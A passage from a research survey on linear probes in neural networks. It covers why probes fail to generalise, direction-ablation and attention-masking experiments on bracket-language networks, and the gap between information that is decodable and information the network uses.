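Other readers fail in the same way. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that readers of language learners' proficiency scored 37.9% lower on a different collection of texts, and attributes the drop to clues such as topic and language that happened to correlate with proficiency in the training texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes readers that perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

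A drop like this has at least two possible causes. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the $R^2$ of readers for two statistical quantities fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and 0.34 on unfamiliar data. The network may have represented the quantities less well, or the new data may have contained less information about them, and the raw scores are compatible with both explanations.

Fitting a new reader on the unfamiliar data tests whether the information is still there in a different form. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this for readers that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Readers trained on one task failed on another, but readers trained and tested on the same task still worked, so the relation between activations and correctness differed between tasks. Dingeto found something similar when the network changed instead of the data. After 1,500 further training steps, readers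 fitted to the earlier version of a network performed nearly at chance. A linear map with an offset, fitted without labels to pairs of old and new activations, completely restored their performance.

Restricting a reader to certain principal components might remove misleading clues, but choosing which components to keep is hard. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) ranked components by their weights in a trained reader and kept the top ones. The resulting readers transferred no better to new data than full-dimensional ones.

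### Removing depth and masking attention

A failing reader is no evidence that a network has stopped using a variable, and an accurate one is no evidence that the network uses it at all. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the bracket networks directly. To remove a reader's directions from an activation h, they subtracted its projection onto them:

$$h'=h-U_rU_r^\top h,$$

where the r columns of $U_r$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions. Removing the depth reader's direction caused no loss of accuracy at all in networks trained on harder bracket languages. For distance, they removed increasing numbers of directions from the main network and compared the loss with that from removing random ones.

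| Directions removed (Sharma and colleagues) | Loss, reader's directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

They then blocked the network's attention to the top of the stack. At each closing bracket, the second layer puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Masking that connection reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, to nearly zero, which shows that the network depends on it. Masking a random connection reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, but a small effect was expected because the random connections carried little attention.

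The evidence that the network doesn't use depth and distance is weaker. The readers' activations come from the last layer, after the attention step has found the opening bracket, so removing a direction there tests whether the output layer depends on it, but not whether the attention step did. When Sharma and colleagues removed the same kind of directions from the query and key vectors, which the network uses to compute attention, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the attention step probably uses the directions.

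The effect of an intervention depends on where in the network it is made. A logistic reader predicts the top of the stack from the last layer with 100% accuracy, and the network depends on this information, yet removing the reader's directions had far less effect than masking the attention connection. In one training run, the network learned to do the lookup in its first layer instead of its second, so the same intervention can have different effects on two networks that perform equally well.

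### Decodable versus used

Some researchers object that comparing readers reveals nothing about a network's computation, since the readers aren't part of it. Several experiments support the objection. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found many readable variables in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing the readers' directions changed the networks' behaviour about as little as removing random ones. Dingeto trained networks so that chosen facts stayed readable, and found that replacing the activations that held those facts barely affected behaviour.

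Readers can also fail to detect information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. They copied the activation at one object's position from a picture with two objects into the same position in a picture with one object. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although linear readers could barely predict the count from such activations. In the last layers, readers predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activation had no effect.

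The low scores in the middle layers may be partly due to overfitting. The readers were trained on about 750 images with 768-dimensional activations, and a linear reader can fit any labels with so few examples. The copied activation may also have affected the answer through something other than a stored count.

One reply to this objection is that readers help narrow down where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A one-dimensional reader was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, and intervening along its direction had the largest effect at layer 5, where the reader was 100% accurate. The reader's results were enough to identify the right range of layers, but not the best layer within it.

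Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a reader's weights were a useful but poor guide to which features affect a model's answers. They took a reader that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder to rank features by how closely they aligned with the reader's weights. They also ranked features by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings, compared with the 2 or 3 expected by chance. On held-out statements, removing shared features changed 12.2% of the model's answers, compared with 8.5% for features in the top 200 only for alignment and 1.0% for random features. When the features were ranked and tested on the same statements, removing 54 shared features changed 27% of answers.

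Readers can also help estimate the most that a proposed explanation or repair could achieve. In the speech models, the best reader of the letter scores gives a rough upper limit on the gain from correcting those scores. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the quality of the reader.

Which claim an experiment supports depends on both results:

| Reader's held-out score | Effect of changing the activation | Supported claim |
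|---|---|---|
| High | Larger than a matched random change | The label is readable there, and the network uses the part that changed |
| High | No larger than a matched random change | The label is readable there, but the network showed no dependence on the tested directions at that point |
| Near chance | Larger than a matched random change | The network uses something there that this reader doesn't detect, which may or may not be the label |
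| Near chance | No larger than a matched random change | No evidence that the label is present or used there |

A matched random change alters the same number of directions by a similar amount. In five of the ten speech comparisons, swapping the label-chosen directions changed the activation less than swapping the answer directions did, by up to a factor of 4.5, which could explain some of the difference in effect. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, however, the label-chosen swap was 2.2 times as large as the answer swap and still changed far fewer answers. Researchers also need to check that the network still produces sensible output after the change, as Tiwari and colleagues did by counting only valid "True" or "False" answers. They should also confirm that some larger change at the same place does affect the output.
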